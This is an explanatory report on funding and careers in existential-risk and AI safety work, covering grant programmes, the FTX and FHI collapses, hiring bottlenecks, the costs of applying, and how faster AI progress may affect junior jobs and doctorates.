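Governments pay for some academic research on existential risk. The European Research Council, for example, gave FHI €2 million for a project on making decisions under extreme uncertainty. Nobody appears to have added up such grants, partly because research councils fund disciplines and rarely have a category for existential risk. American academics may soon have less public money to apply for. Scientific American's *Inside U.S. labs at a moment of fear—and unexpected promise* reports that the Trump administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by 55%, although Congress would have to agree.

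### Grants for changing career

A career-transition grant pays an individual to retrain or do trial work before having a job in the field. For years, the Long-Term Future Fund was a natural place to apply. It offered $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects, and applicants could apply at any time without an introduction. A physicist, for instance, might have asked for six months' living costs to finish a first AI safety project. From 2017, the fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The average grant was therefore about $42,000.

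The only available success rate comes from the machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF)*. According to the summary, the fund accepted 19.3% of applications in 2023 and the median grant was $25,000. The summary also puts the fund's total giving at $20 million, well below the figure from the fund's successor, so the 19.3% may be wrong too. If it is roughly right, an applicant had a better chance of a grant than of an offer from MATS, which accepted 5.7% of applicants in summer 2026, though the two probably attracted different people.

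Applicants could also wait a long time for an answer. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, one of the managers admits that the fund did not stay fast and reliable as applications grew. One applicant commented under *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* that they had emailed twice in four months without a reply, and the fund apologised. A long delay can do more harm than a quick rejection, because the applicant doesn't know whether to accept another job.

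The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed it in 2026. Its outgoing head explains in *Closing the LTFF* that other grantmakers now offer many small grants, including career-transition grants, and that the managers have work they consider more valuable. Another reason was that the fund was legally housed at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and grants to individuals, companies or people working near politics could create legal or reputational trouble for the centre. The outgoing head had begun to avoid some of these grants.

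Two programmes have taken over most of this work. The Transformative AI Fund accepts applications from individuals and typically gives less than $150,000. It started with about $1 million, enough for about 24 grants of the old fund's average size, and was seeking more money. Lightcone Commons, which uses the S-process, planned to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round and then hold a round about every three months. It can also fund individuals and, with applicants' consent, it imported most of the old fund's applications. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, also began making small, fast grants in 2026.

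A newcomer therefore has several places to apply for funding, at least in AI. But a grant is worth less than a salary of the same size, because the recipient usually has to pay for things an employer would cover, such as a pension and sick leave. The grant also ends on a fixed date, whether or not the recipient has found a job.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the main donor to the FTX Future Fund. The fund launched in February 2022 and aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, Reuters). FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The fund's staff resigned the same day and warned that it probably couldn't honour its promises.

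Korbinian Kettnaker had started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October. The fund had awarded him $158,000 for his fees and living costs but had not yet paid it. He expected the money before his first end-of-term bill. After the collapse, his college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He couldn't, so he asked to put his place on hold and left the next day. Students and employees often start, as he did, after an award is signed but before it is paid.

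People who had already received their money might have to return it. Under American bankruptcy law, a court can order the return of payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy filing, in this case from mid-August 2022. A researcher who had spent a September grant on rent could still owe it to FTX's creditors. One American student told Howcroft they were trying to return more than $150,000. A lawyer whom about a dozen recipients had contacted said many would wait to see what happened.

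Effective Ventures, the legal home of several effective altruism projects, settled with the FTX bankruptcy estate. Its British and American charities paid the estate $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX in 2022, according to *EV updates*. For individuals, most of the risk of having to repay ended in November 2024, the deadline for new claims. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* said that recipients were probably safe if the estate had not filed a complaint against them and they had not agreed to extend the deadline. By then, some had spent two years not knowing whether they would have to repay the money.

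Other donors tried to limit the damage. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, Open Philanthropy invited people who had lost FTX money to apply for help, and asked anyone who might contribute more than $250,000 to get in touch. The offer was useful to people with few other options, but it also meant that those who had lost one large donor had to turn to another that already dominated the field.

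### MacArthur's exit from nuclear work

The MacArthur Foundation left nuclear-risk funding much more slowly. It announced the decision in February 2021 and committed to a final set of grants, which came to $30 million, according to its *$21 million to support a stronger more diverse nuclear field*. Its *Nuclear Challenges* explains that it made the last of these grants in 2022 and expected the projects to finish in 2024. Grantees therefore had time to look for other money before their projects ended.

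Nuclear work had few sources of private money. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) estimated that private donors gave about $47 million a year, nearly a third of which (about $15 million) came from MacArthur. Longview planned to give about $10 million a year, which would leave about $5 million of MacArthur's annual giving unreplaced. If an analyst costs $150,000 a year, including office space, that $5 million would pay for about 33 analysts.

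A new donor who replaced the whole sum would not necessarily have saved the same jobs. MacArthur had supported several organisations that had few other major funders, and the new donor might have preferred different ones. Toma thought some groups should perhaps merge or close, but she still predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain" from the field.

Toma knows nuclear philanthropy well, but she was writing to attract donors to it, and there is no count of how many specialists left. The reason given for the exit may also have hurt the field. The MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* says the foundation left because a review concluded that the programme would not meet its ambitious goals in time. Other foundations could take this as a sign that money achieves little here, even though nuclear diplomacy also depends on governments that no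 foundation controls.

### How Oxford's institute closed with money unspent

FHI had the opposite problem from Kettnaker, a grant it couldn't spend much of. Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million in 2018, roughly three times what the institute had received in its first eleven years. The donation behind the grant was the largest in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. According to Sandberg, much of the money stayed unspent because the faculty had too little administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped the institute from hiring at all.

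The Future of Humanity Institute had recently had about 40 staff when a freeze on its hiring and fundraising began in 2020. The freeze ended no jobs immediately, but staff were on two- or three-year contracts, so people were always leaving, and the institute could replace them only occasionally, after negotiation. By June 2022 it had shrunk to its 2017 size, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

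More money would not have helped the institute. Jan Kulveit led a Covid forecasting project there and was offered a donation to expand it, partly by hiring outside software engineers. The university found the grant too hard to accept, and the expansion never happened. The institute also asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give it more independence. Staff told Ough that this was badly received.

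The two sides disagree about who was to blame. The former staff who spoke to Ough believed that the faculty wanted to stifle their work. Sandberg recalls that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to work there, wrote that the institute kept suffering serious consequences for being uncooperative. Some of its offences were small, such as forgetting to cancel a visitor's SIM card and leaving the faculty with the bill. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, saw a deeper difference in values, with the philosophers prizing well-cited papers in prestigious journals and the institute prizing ideas that could improve the world.

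Both explanations seem partly right. Sandberg admits that he and his colleagues did too little to build a relationship with the faculty. Ough's article probably gives more of the institute's side, because the faculty's chair declined to comment and Oxford gave Ough only a short statement about reviewing its research structures. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional centre in the same faculty, was still running when FHI closed, so the faculty could evidently tolerate an institute that studied similar questions.

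In January 2023, a racist email that Nick Bostrom, the institute's founder, had written in 1996 came to light and added to the institute's difficulties. He apologised, but Oxford suspended him during an investigation and forbade him to contact his colleagues, which left his staff without a director for months when they badly needed one. The investigation ended in his favour that August. Bostrom says the university told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure, and that the reason was a lack of capacity to manage the institute.

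In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned in March 2024 that the institute was closing, when a university IT worker came to his desk and said he would have to return his computer. The institute closed on 16 April.

The best-known staff found other jobs. Toby Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School, Sandberg joined a new centre for the study of the long-term future, and Stuart Armstrong co-founded an AI company. Sandberg says the younger researchers who left during the freeze have also done well, but he doesn't say how many stayed in research. GovAI had been the institute's largest team until 2021, when it left the university to escape the faculty's restrictions. It could then hire on its own terms. FHI's senior staff had also considered leaving, but stayed because they valued the connection with Oxford.

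### Whether a few donors discourage dissent

The best-known critics of the field's dependence on a few donors are Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at FHI and CSER when they wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021). The paper argued that the field had built its definitions and priorities on contested beliefs about morality and technology that few people share. When they published it, Cremer and Kemp reported that senior scholars had privately warned them that researchers could lose their funding if they criticised leading figures in effective altruism. They said they didn't know whether this fear was justified, but they objected to its existence and to a handful of rich donors and their advisers steering a whole field.

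A funder can discourage dissent without punishing anyone. A researcher who depends on one foundation may drop a critical paper because she can't tell how the grantmaker will react. Outsiders never see the dropped paper, so this part of the argument is hard to prove or disprove.

Funders' effect on what people study is easier to show. The Chicago lab's narrower fellowship may be one example. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an outside count, found that about 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money that year went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. The outgoing head of the Long-Term Future Fund has described passing over unusual grants to avoid trouble for the fund's host, though the concern was legal and reputational risk more than opinion.

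Funders and the organisations they support can also have very close ties. Fortune (2022) reported that the FTX Future Fund gave $15 million to Longview, whose website listed among its advisers Nick Beckstead, the fund's chief executive, and William MacAskill, who also advised the fund. The fund may have had good reasons for the grant, but a researcher who had criticised either man could reasonably have worried about applying to the fund or to Longview.

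Defenders of donor funding can reply that other funders narrow research too. From 2005 to 2016, for example, about 60% of FHI's money came from the Martin School at Oxford and 20% from the reinsurer Amlin, which paid for research on whether sharing risk models led insurers to make the same mistakes. Sandberg calls that work useful but not a natural fit. He says unrestricted money from Open Philanthropy finally let the institute expand in the ways its members thought would do the most good.

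This shows that a sympathetic donor can give researchers more freedom than a research council or a company can. But it doesn't fully answer Cremer and Kemp, because by Sandberg's own account the foundation shared the institute's mission, so the freedom went to people who already agreed with the donor about what mattered.

Funders have also made some changes that could reduce any one person's influence. In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, more than double the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. That was about a fifth of its total giving across all causes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a panel of advisers. The Transformative AI Fund takes unsolicited applications and promises quarterly reports on what it supports and why.

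These changes spread decisions among more people, but many of them already know one another. Tallinn and Moskovitz are both paying for the first round of Lightcone Commons, managers of the old Long-Term Future Fund are helping to evaluate it, and that fund's former head advises its successor. An applicant whose ideas don't appeal to this circle may therefore be rejected several times for much the same reason.

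Hobson's post at CSER and the open disagreement that Bliss observed among lawyers are some evidence that critics are not generally silent. However, questioning a colleague in a meeting is much safer than publishing criticism of the foundation that funds it. There is fairly good evidence that donors shape which topics people work on, but much weaker evidence that they punish critics. An anonymous survey could ask researchers, including those who have left, whether they ever dropped a paper for fear of losing funding.

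### Where the money stands in late 2026

Donors now have far more money for AI safety than they did two years ago. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026. It thinks AI capable of transforming society could arrive within a few years and wants organisations to grow before other large donors appear.

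This should make jobs easier to fund, and Coefficient Giving is encouraging its grantees to raise salaries. Many of the new posts will be at young organisations, though. Coefficient Giving gave $160 million to Resolution, a new group under Geoffrey Irving that will do alignment research. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it also approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. Someone who joins such an organisation may have several years of secure funding but can't yet know whether it will work well. Coefficient Giving also expects to keep refusing many good proposals, so the growth won't reach every employer.

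Much of the field's new funding may come from AI companies and their shareholders. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give to charity. Ransohoff expects much of the early spending to go towards making the arrival of advanced AI turn out well. Even a small part of that money would far exceed what the field receives today, but people don't always give what they intend to.

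The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, has already started work on AI resilience, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the safety of models. An OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs that work. If the foundation paid an institute to test AI models, and the institute found that OpenAI's newest one was dangerous, publishing the result might lower the value of the shares that would pay for the institute's next grant. The same conflict arises with gifts from employees who still own shares in their company, and with Moskovitz's charity, which received his stake in Anthropic.

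Several funders with different interests would be safer than one. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several foundations in 2023 to set up a shared fund for safety research, now worth over $10 million. The fund continued after its first manager, the Meridian Institute, decided to wind down, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. No single company has full control over who receives the money, but sharing a fund doesn't help if all the companies would dislike the same finding. It also wouldn't protect researchers if AI shares collapsed and many donors became poorer at once. FTX's grantees have already suffered from relying on a donor whose fortune depended on one volatile industry.

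Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants also grew, from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million by about September 2026. Biosecurity's share of its combined spending on AI and biosecurity changed little, from about 15% in 2024 to perhaps 13% in 2026, and the 2026 share may rise because the biosecurity total doesn't cover the whole year. The OpenAI Foundation's interest in biosecurity could bring more money.

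Funding for nuclear risk work has fared worse. MacArthur has left the field, and the Transformative AI Fund will support nuclear and biosecurity projects only if they involve AI. There is no recent total to show whether Longview and others have filled the gap. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed more than seven times as much to AI as Toma estimated all private donors gave to nuclear work in a year.

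## Competition for posts, who is left out and who leaves

Even an organisation with plenty of money can take on only as many beginners as its senior staff can supervise. This is a large part of why employers in AI safety turn away hundreds of applicants and still report a shortage. Employers working on pandemics, nuclear war and other hazards seem to have published much less about their hiring, so the evidence is mostly about AI.

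### Why employers reject so many people and still can't hire

Suppose an institute has money for twenty junior researchers but only two senior ones, who can each supervise three people. It will fill six junior posts whether 60 people apply or 600. A third senior researcher would make room for three more juniors.

Employers described a similar problem in interviews MATS held in late 2025. Supervision gets worse when a senior researcher takes on too many people, so employers look for applicants who need very little of it. Few beginners can prove that they need so little. Employers give the most weight to a recommendation from a trusted colleague who has worked with the applicant, ahead of publications and interviews. Ordinary academic references count for little because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A few large employers had enough supervisors, but internal headcount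 limits stopped them from hiring.

Meanwhile, the number of trained beginners is growing fast. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published material on hiring, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. The review gives no method for this figure, so it may be some way off. McAleese estimated that the whole field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025. His estimate was probably too low, and some fellows go back to university or take a second fellowship, but there clearly aren't enough jobs for all the fellows.

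The reviewer also found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. Either good applicants are scarce despite the number who apply, or the programmes fail to recognise them. The second explanation is plausible, since even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well, and someone with thousands of applications to read can't spend long on each.

*AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 posts that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026, not including the leading AI companies. About four (6%) were open to beginners, and about 32 (46%) had explicitly senior titles. A post counted as open to beginners if its title included a word such as "intern" or "junior", or if the advertisement asked for two years' experience or less. Giving no minimum didn't qualify a post as open to beginners, so 6% may be too low. But employers fill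 many senior posts without advertising them, so beginners' share of all hiring could be smaller.

The table shows which people employers find scarce, according to the MATS interviews and the review.

| Kind of work | Whom employers struggle to find |
|---|---|
| Technical research | Researchers who can choose good questions and supervise others; research managers; information-security specialists |
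| Policy | People who combine technical knowledge with experience of government; experienced political operators |
| Operations | Heads of operations and chiefs of staff who also know the field |
| Grantmaking | People with broad knowledge, good contacts and an eye for errors in a proposal |

Evidence on policy roles is limited. MATS interviewed fewer policy employers than technical ones, and the most thorough public account the reviewer could find was from 2023. The evidence on leaders and founders is only anecdotal. The reviewer suspects that when an organisation can't find a director, a researcher sometimes takes the job out of duty, and outsiders never learn that the search failed.

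Operations posts often attract hundreds of applicants, but in the reviewer's account almost none of them meet the employer's expectations. Employers want senior people who are committed to the cause, but they mostly find committed juniors or experienced people who don't share their concerns. One reader of Marais's post argued that if demand for generalists were so high, nobody would have to work unpaid for months to get a job. The reader wanted organisations to say that they lack highly skilled generalists, which would at least be fairer to applicants.

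Published figures show many applicants per post. Successif, a nonprofit that advises mid-career and senior professionals, reported in July 2025 that jobs in reducing AI risk attract hundreds of applicants and sometimes more than a thousand. In 2026 one organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. According to *On failing to get EA jobs* (2024), the Center for Human-Compatible AI had 600 applicants for 20 places, or 30 per place.

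These ratios exaggerate the competition because the same people apply for many posts. If 500 people apply for the same 20 posts, each post attracts 500 applicants, although there are only 25 people per post. Even so, 480 of them would not get one.

### What a year of applications costs

In 2019 a pseudonymous author posted *After one year of applying for EA jobs* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The author had applied for 20 posts in twelve months, at organisations such as Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. None of the applications led to an offer, even though the author had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers.

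The post lists the hours spent on each application. The application to FHI's research scholars programme took 50 hours and ended with a second work test. A biosecurity grant application took 40 hours. Two other applications took 32 hours each and ended after a work trial. The total was about 300 hours, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work. Including the time spent looking for vacancies and researching visas would roughly double it. The author received some payment for only four of the 20 applications.

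Not every application ended in rejection. The author withdrew from three, one of them because of visa problems. One employer decided not to hire anybody, and another never replied. Even so, the author began to feel some resentment towards a movement that kept saying how badly it needed people, and wished they had known the odds and looked at other careers sooner.

More recent accounts are similar. In *Rejected from all the “EA” Jobs you applied for?* (September 2025), guneyulasturker described repeated rejection as normal even for able and hardworking people. In *Applying to EA orgs?* (October 2025), a recruiter at AIM described applying to 16 organisations and spending more than 100 hours before getting the job. By then the recruiter had already held four part-time roles in effective altruism and sat on an organisation's board for two years. AIM mainly helps to found charities in global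 health and animal welfare, so the parallel with existential-risk research isn't exact. Marais's 2026 account describes six months of largely unpaid effort.

People who write posts about their job searches aren't a random sample, and one offer from 16 applications is little evidence that things have improved since 2019. The accounts do agree that applying takes a lot of time. *Thank You For Your Time*, a survey of 91 job seekers in August and September 2023, found that applying for jobs in effective altruism took more time than applying elsewhere because of the work tests and trials. Even a paid test is hard to fit around a full-time job.

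Employers have good reason to use tests, which give people without contacts a chance to show what they can do. *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* favours trying one's own professional network first and opening a full hiring round only if that fails. This would save hundreds of people a wasted application but shut out people outside that network. A better compromise, from *On failing to get EA jobs*, is to begin with a short form and ask for more of applicants' time only at later stages. Programmes could also refer their strongest rejected candidates to one another, as the 2026 review suggests, so that a near miss at one helps a candidate at another.

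### Moving in mid-career

A three-month fellowship may be the best-paid work a recent graduate has had, but someone with an established career usually loses money by taking one. For example, a manager on £90,000 a year earns about £21,000 in twelve weeks, so a fellowship that pays £12,000 would cost them £9,000. They may also have to resign to take it, with no job promised at the end.

By July 2025 Successif had advised more than 200 mid-career and senior professionals in over 400 sessions. Many had been experts in their previous work and now doubted that they had anything to contribute. Some felt guilty towards their families or long-standing colleagues. Clients also worried about money, moving and disrupting family life. Successif noticed that they sometimes avoided these worries by taking more courses, which feel safer than applying for jobs.

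In Successif's account of its advising, one client talked to about 100 people before finding a suitable post, and those conversations led to the key referral. Another volunteered for four organisations, giving one an hour a week for three months and another a single two-hour workshop, and was eventually invited to join an advisory board. None of the four had advertised for help. These cases show that experienced people can enter the field through persistence and contacts. But the account gives no success rate, and a seat on an advisory board may not pay a salary.

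People who change careers can also lose considerable rank. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* is by someone who ran a private school in Abu Dhabi for ten years, then became a learning and evaluation associate in London and later a consultant, before getting a full-time job as an AI safety adviser. Judging by the job titles, this person spent several years in roles less senior than running the school.

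Employers complain about a lack of senior people but don't hire more of these applicants, partly because the applicants lack experience in the field. A hospital administrator may have managed fifty people and still be unable to tell a promising AI safety experiment from a dull one. According to the 2026 review, organisations can usually hire from outside for finance and legal work, but they want programme managers who already know the field. Some employers think a capable senior professional could learn enough in a few weeks. Others doubt this is possible without a lot of individual mentoring, and the people who could provide it have no time.

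Prejudice may also play a part. A public-health worker with more than 20 years' experience, most of it in government, heard from several people that former officials are too rigid for AI safety. She replied that public-health staff constantly make decisions with too little information. A reader of Marais's post reported that many people asking questions at an online session for generalists believed they had faced age discrimination, but didn't claim that they were right. The reader was responding to Ben West, the hiring manager who recruits through people he knows. West had worried that "senior" in a job title deters talented young people and attracts untalented old ones. He denied any reluctance to hire older people and said he only wanted a word that meant skill rather than years.

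High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced people change career, estimates that it supported more than 50 moves into high-impact work in 2025, which is a lot for the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff. It has removed some earlier cases from its records because the moves never happened. But the 2025 figure covers every cause it works on, not just existential risk, and some of these people would have moved without help. Its directory lists over 4,500 professionals and about 290 organisations, or roughly 15 candidates for each employer.

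### Who is missing

In Rethink Priorities' 2020 survey of the effective altruism movement, from which the field draws many of its recruits, about seven in ten respondents were men and about three-quarters were white. These figures are not direct evidence about the staff of research institutes, but Successif reports that work on AI risk can look like a white, male-dominated environment to newcomers, which creates particular difficulties for women and other under-represented groups. Hiring by referral probably helps preserve this pattern, since people tend to know others like themselves.

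Most posts are in a few places. The 2026 review notes that people working on American policy usually have to live in Washington or spend a lot of time there, while EU policy staff will probably need to be in Brussels. Some government jobs also require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree. One reader of the review complained that discussions of talent leave out most of the world, and that the few openings for applicants from anywhere are for technical people. A policy researcher in Nairobi can't apply for the Chicago lab's fellowship or GovAI's Washington one unless they already have the right to work in the United States. In-person work tests that last several days can require an additional visa and flight.

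Some barriers would remain even if every job were remote. Khvostov points out that introductory material on AI safety often assumes readers know American or British career customs, the culture of effective altruism and LessWrong, and a particular style of public reasoning. Translating the material would not by itself remove these barriers. Khvostov suggests local routes into the field for skilled mid-career people, who may have the right experience but not know how to present it to a foreign employer.

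Class is harder to measure, but the costs of entry give some idea of its effect. Another applicant, replying to the 2019 post, described travelling from Germany to San Francisco for a conference to get career advice and find out about jobs. The trip cost between $1,000 and $5,000, or between 10% and 50% of the applicant's available savings. The applicant got a place at FHI that year, after spending at least 220 hours on changing career. Somebody with children or debts might not have been able to take that risk.

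Karen Maria Alston, who was trying to enter AI safety herself, asked under Marais's post whether the field selects people who can afford a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. Marais wondered if this might be partly appropriate, because jobs that depend on a few donors will always be uncertain. That is true of the jobs, but a person's tolerance for uncertainty depends on their savings as well as their temperament, and unpaid work seems a poor way to test for it.

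Fellowships with a stipend and housing remove some of this barrier, although applicants often need to have done unpaid work to get one. Other efforts to widen entry have had mixed results. The Legal Priorities Project's 2022 summer institute was very international, but newcomers were much less likely to take part than applicants who already knew its ideas. Kairos, a nonprofit that supports university AI safety groups, has only a few employees but reaches many students. The 2026 review found nothing comparable for older professionals.

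Programmes could find out where they lose people by publishing the sex, nationality and family background of their applicants and fellows. If women made up 30% of both groups, the programme would need to look at its advertising and at the student groups that send it people. If they made up 30% of applicants but only 15% of fellows, it would need to look at its selection.

### Where people go when they leave

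There seems to be no systematic record of departures. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* gives a rough estimate that about a fifth of former fellows no longer work in AI safety. However, winning a fellowship is the hardest stage, and the estimate leaves out everybody who gave up before then, who are probably the larger group.

Money and exhaustion explain some of these losses. Alston wrote that one of her career mentors was leaving because of family obligations and the need to earn an income. Eighteen experienced people were interviewed in 2026 about their attempts to enter AI safety, and seven had reached a point where carrying on no longer felt sustainable. Marais had also heard rumours of exploitation, though she gave no specific cases. Newcomers need to do unpaid work to get paid work, and others expect them to make sacrifices for an important cause, so an organisation could easily take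 advantage of them.

Successif tries to make rejection easier to bear. One client set monthly targets, such as five declined applications and five unanswered messages, so that each one counted as progress. This may well keep people applying, but it doesn't help them judge whether to continue. Many applicants never learn why an employer turned them down, so they can't tell whether they lacked a skill or were unlucky.

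Others leave because their contract or grant ends, as happened during FHI's hiring freeze and after FTX collapsed. Some stop applying for jobs and start their own project or consultancy, which keeps them in the field but without a salary at first.

Leaving isn't always a loss. An epidemiologist who fails to get a job at an existential-risk institute and joins a national health agency may do more about pandemics there. *Applying to EA orgs?*, written by a recruiter, also urges readers not to treat getting hired by an effective altruism organisation as the goal. But it is a waste when someone spends a year learning about AI safety and then goes back to unrelated work because nobody had time to supervise them.

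### Taking a job at an AI company

People who care about existential risk disagree most sharply over moves to the companies that build the most capable AI. Those in favour argue that the companies will build it anyway, so they should have strong safety teams. Staff can study models that outsiders can't see, with far more computing power than a university has. They also learn quickly by working alongside very good engineers.

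The MATS interviews support part of this argument. Employers distinguished research on new safety methods from putting those methods into products. A safety measure has to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and MATS concluded that nobody can study this properly from outside the companies. But companies mostly give product work to engineers they already employ. A former MATS fellow is more likely to join a research team, where colleagues may value a finding but not add it to the product.

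Critics worry that safety researchers at AI companies lack independence. Their salaries and shares depend on the company's success, which makes it harder for them to conclude that the company is doing harm, and the company can decide what they publish. Their work may also add to the danger if it makes a model easier to sell and so helps fund a more powerful one. Because these companies already attract excellent people, an extra researcher may make more difference at a nonprofit or government institute that struggles to hire. Some funders and mentors therefore dislike the idea of fellowships training people for these companies.

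Whether it makes sense to work at an AI company to reduce risk probably depends on the job. Someone who wants to test an unreleased model for dangerous abilities may have to work at the company or get its cooperation, whereas many experiments on how models work are possible with publicly available ones. Before accepting an offer, an applicant could ask whether the team has ever delayed a release and whether it can publish results that embarrass the company. Taking a job that simply makes AI more capable, in the hope of gaining influence later, seems hardest to justify. Little public evidence shows how often safety staff change a company's decisions, so the case that they have influence rests mostly on plausible argument.

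People can return to nonprofit work, as Cullen O'Keefe did when he left OpenAI for LawAI. But nonprofits usually pay less, so returning gets harder once someone has a mortgage that depends on a company salary.

### What faster AI means for junior posts and long degrees

All of these decisions would change if AI could soon do the research itself. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow things down substantially. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The forecasters belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the milestone soonest among them, had previously given it only a 50% chance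 of arriving before 2029.

Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself causes perhaps 80% of the speed-up, which would put the world about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. But METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At 1.3, AI's contribution would be quite modest, and the forecast would lose much of its support.

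Epoch AI's tests of the same month give a different impression. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The tasks came from Epoch's own work and, in the October round, ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch was still recruiting for research, design, product and media posts that month.

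The two results are compatible. Epoch measured what models could do in November 2026, while the AI Futures Project predicted what they would do in 2027. AI can also speed up research a great deal before it can replace a researcher. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models averaged 65%. Less than a month later, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although GPT-6.2 Astra was still at 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in under a month but still fell short of the employee standard, so the last part of a task may be the hardest to automate.

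Both results suggest less demand for junior staff who mainly carry out other people's instructions. The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected this within two to five years. They said experienced engineers get more out of AI coding tools because they notice bad designs, whereas juniors often accept poor code that somebody later has to rewrite. If the AI Futures Project is right, the change could come before someone who starts a fellowship in 2027 has finished a funded extension. Jobs that depend on personal trust or legal authority, such as negotiating with officials, would probably last longer.

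Epoch's results suggest that juniors will still have work in the near future, but more of it will be checking a model's draft and deciding which findings matter. Applicants might therefore do better to show employers why they chose a question, or abandoned a result, than how fast they can write code. The employers' forecast could be wrong. When a reader asked how well MATS's similar 2024 report had held up, its author said that nobody had formally checked.

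People usually learn judgement by spending years in junior jobs, so organisations that stop hiring juniors may also end up with fewer people to promote. This would hardly matter if AI overtakes the best researchers in 2027, but if that takes another ten years, the shortage of supervisors will get worse.

A long doctorate makes more sense if AI progresses slowly. A student who starts in October 2027 will finish in 2030 at the earliest, and on the AI Futures Project's forecast, AI might overtake human researchers during the first term. Anyone confident in that forecast has reason to look for work that can matter within a year. But the forecasts change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an easier milestone, the automation of software engineering at an AI company, from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had made the previous forecast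 only three months earlier. Forecasts will change many times during a four-year degree, and if progress is slower, the degree gives students time to develop the research judgement that employers can't find.

A student also has to consider the alternatives to a doctorate. Someone with an offer of a good research job can take it and apply for a doctorate a year later, losing little if the forecast turns out to be wrong. Someone without an offer may otherwise spend another 300 hours on applications, whereas a funded doctorate pays for three or four years of research, longer than most contracts in this field. A doctorate makes most sense if the student can change topic, take leave for a fellowship or stop early with a master's. A self-funded doctorate on a fixed topic that will be useful only once the thesis is finished is much harder to recommend.
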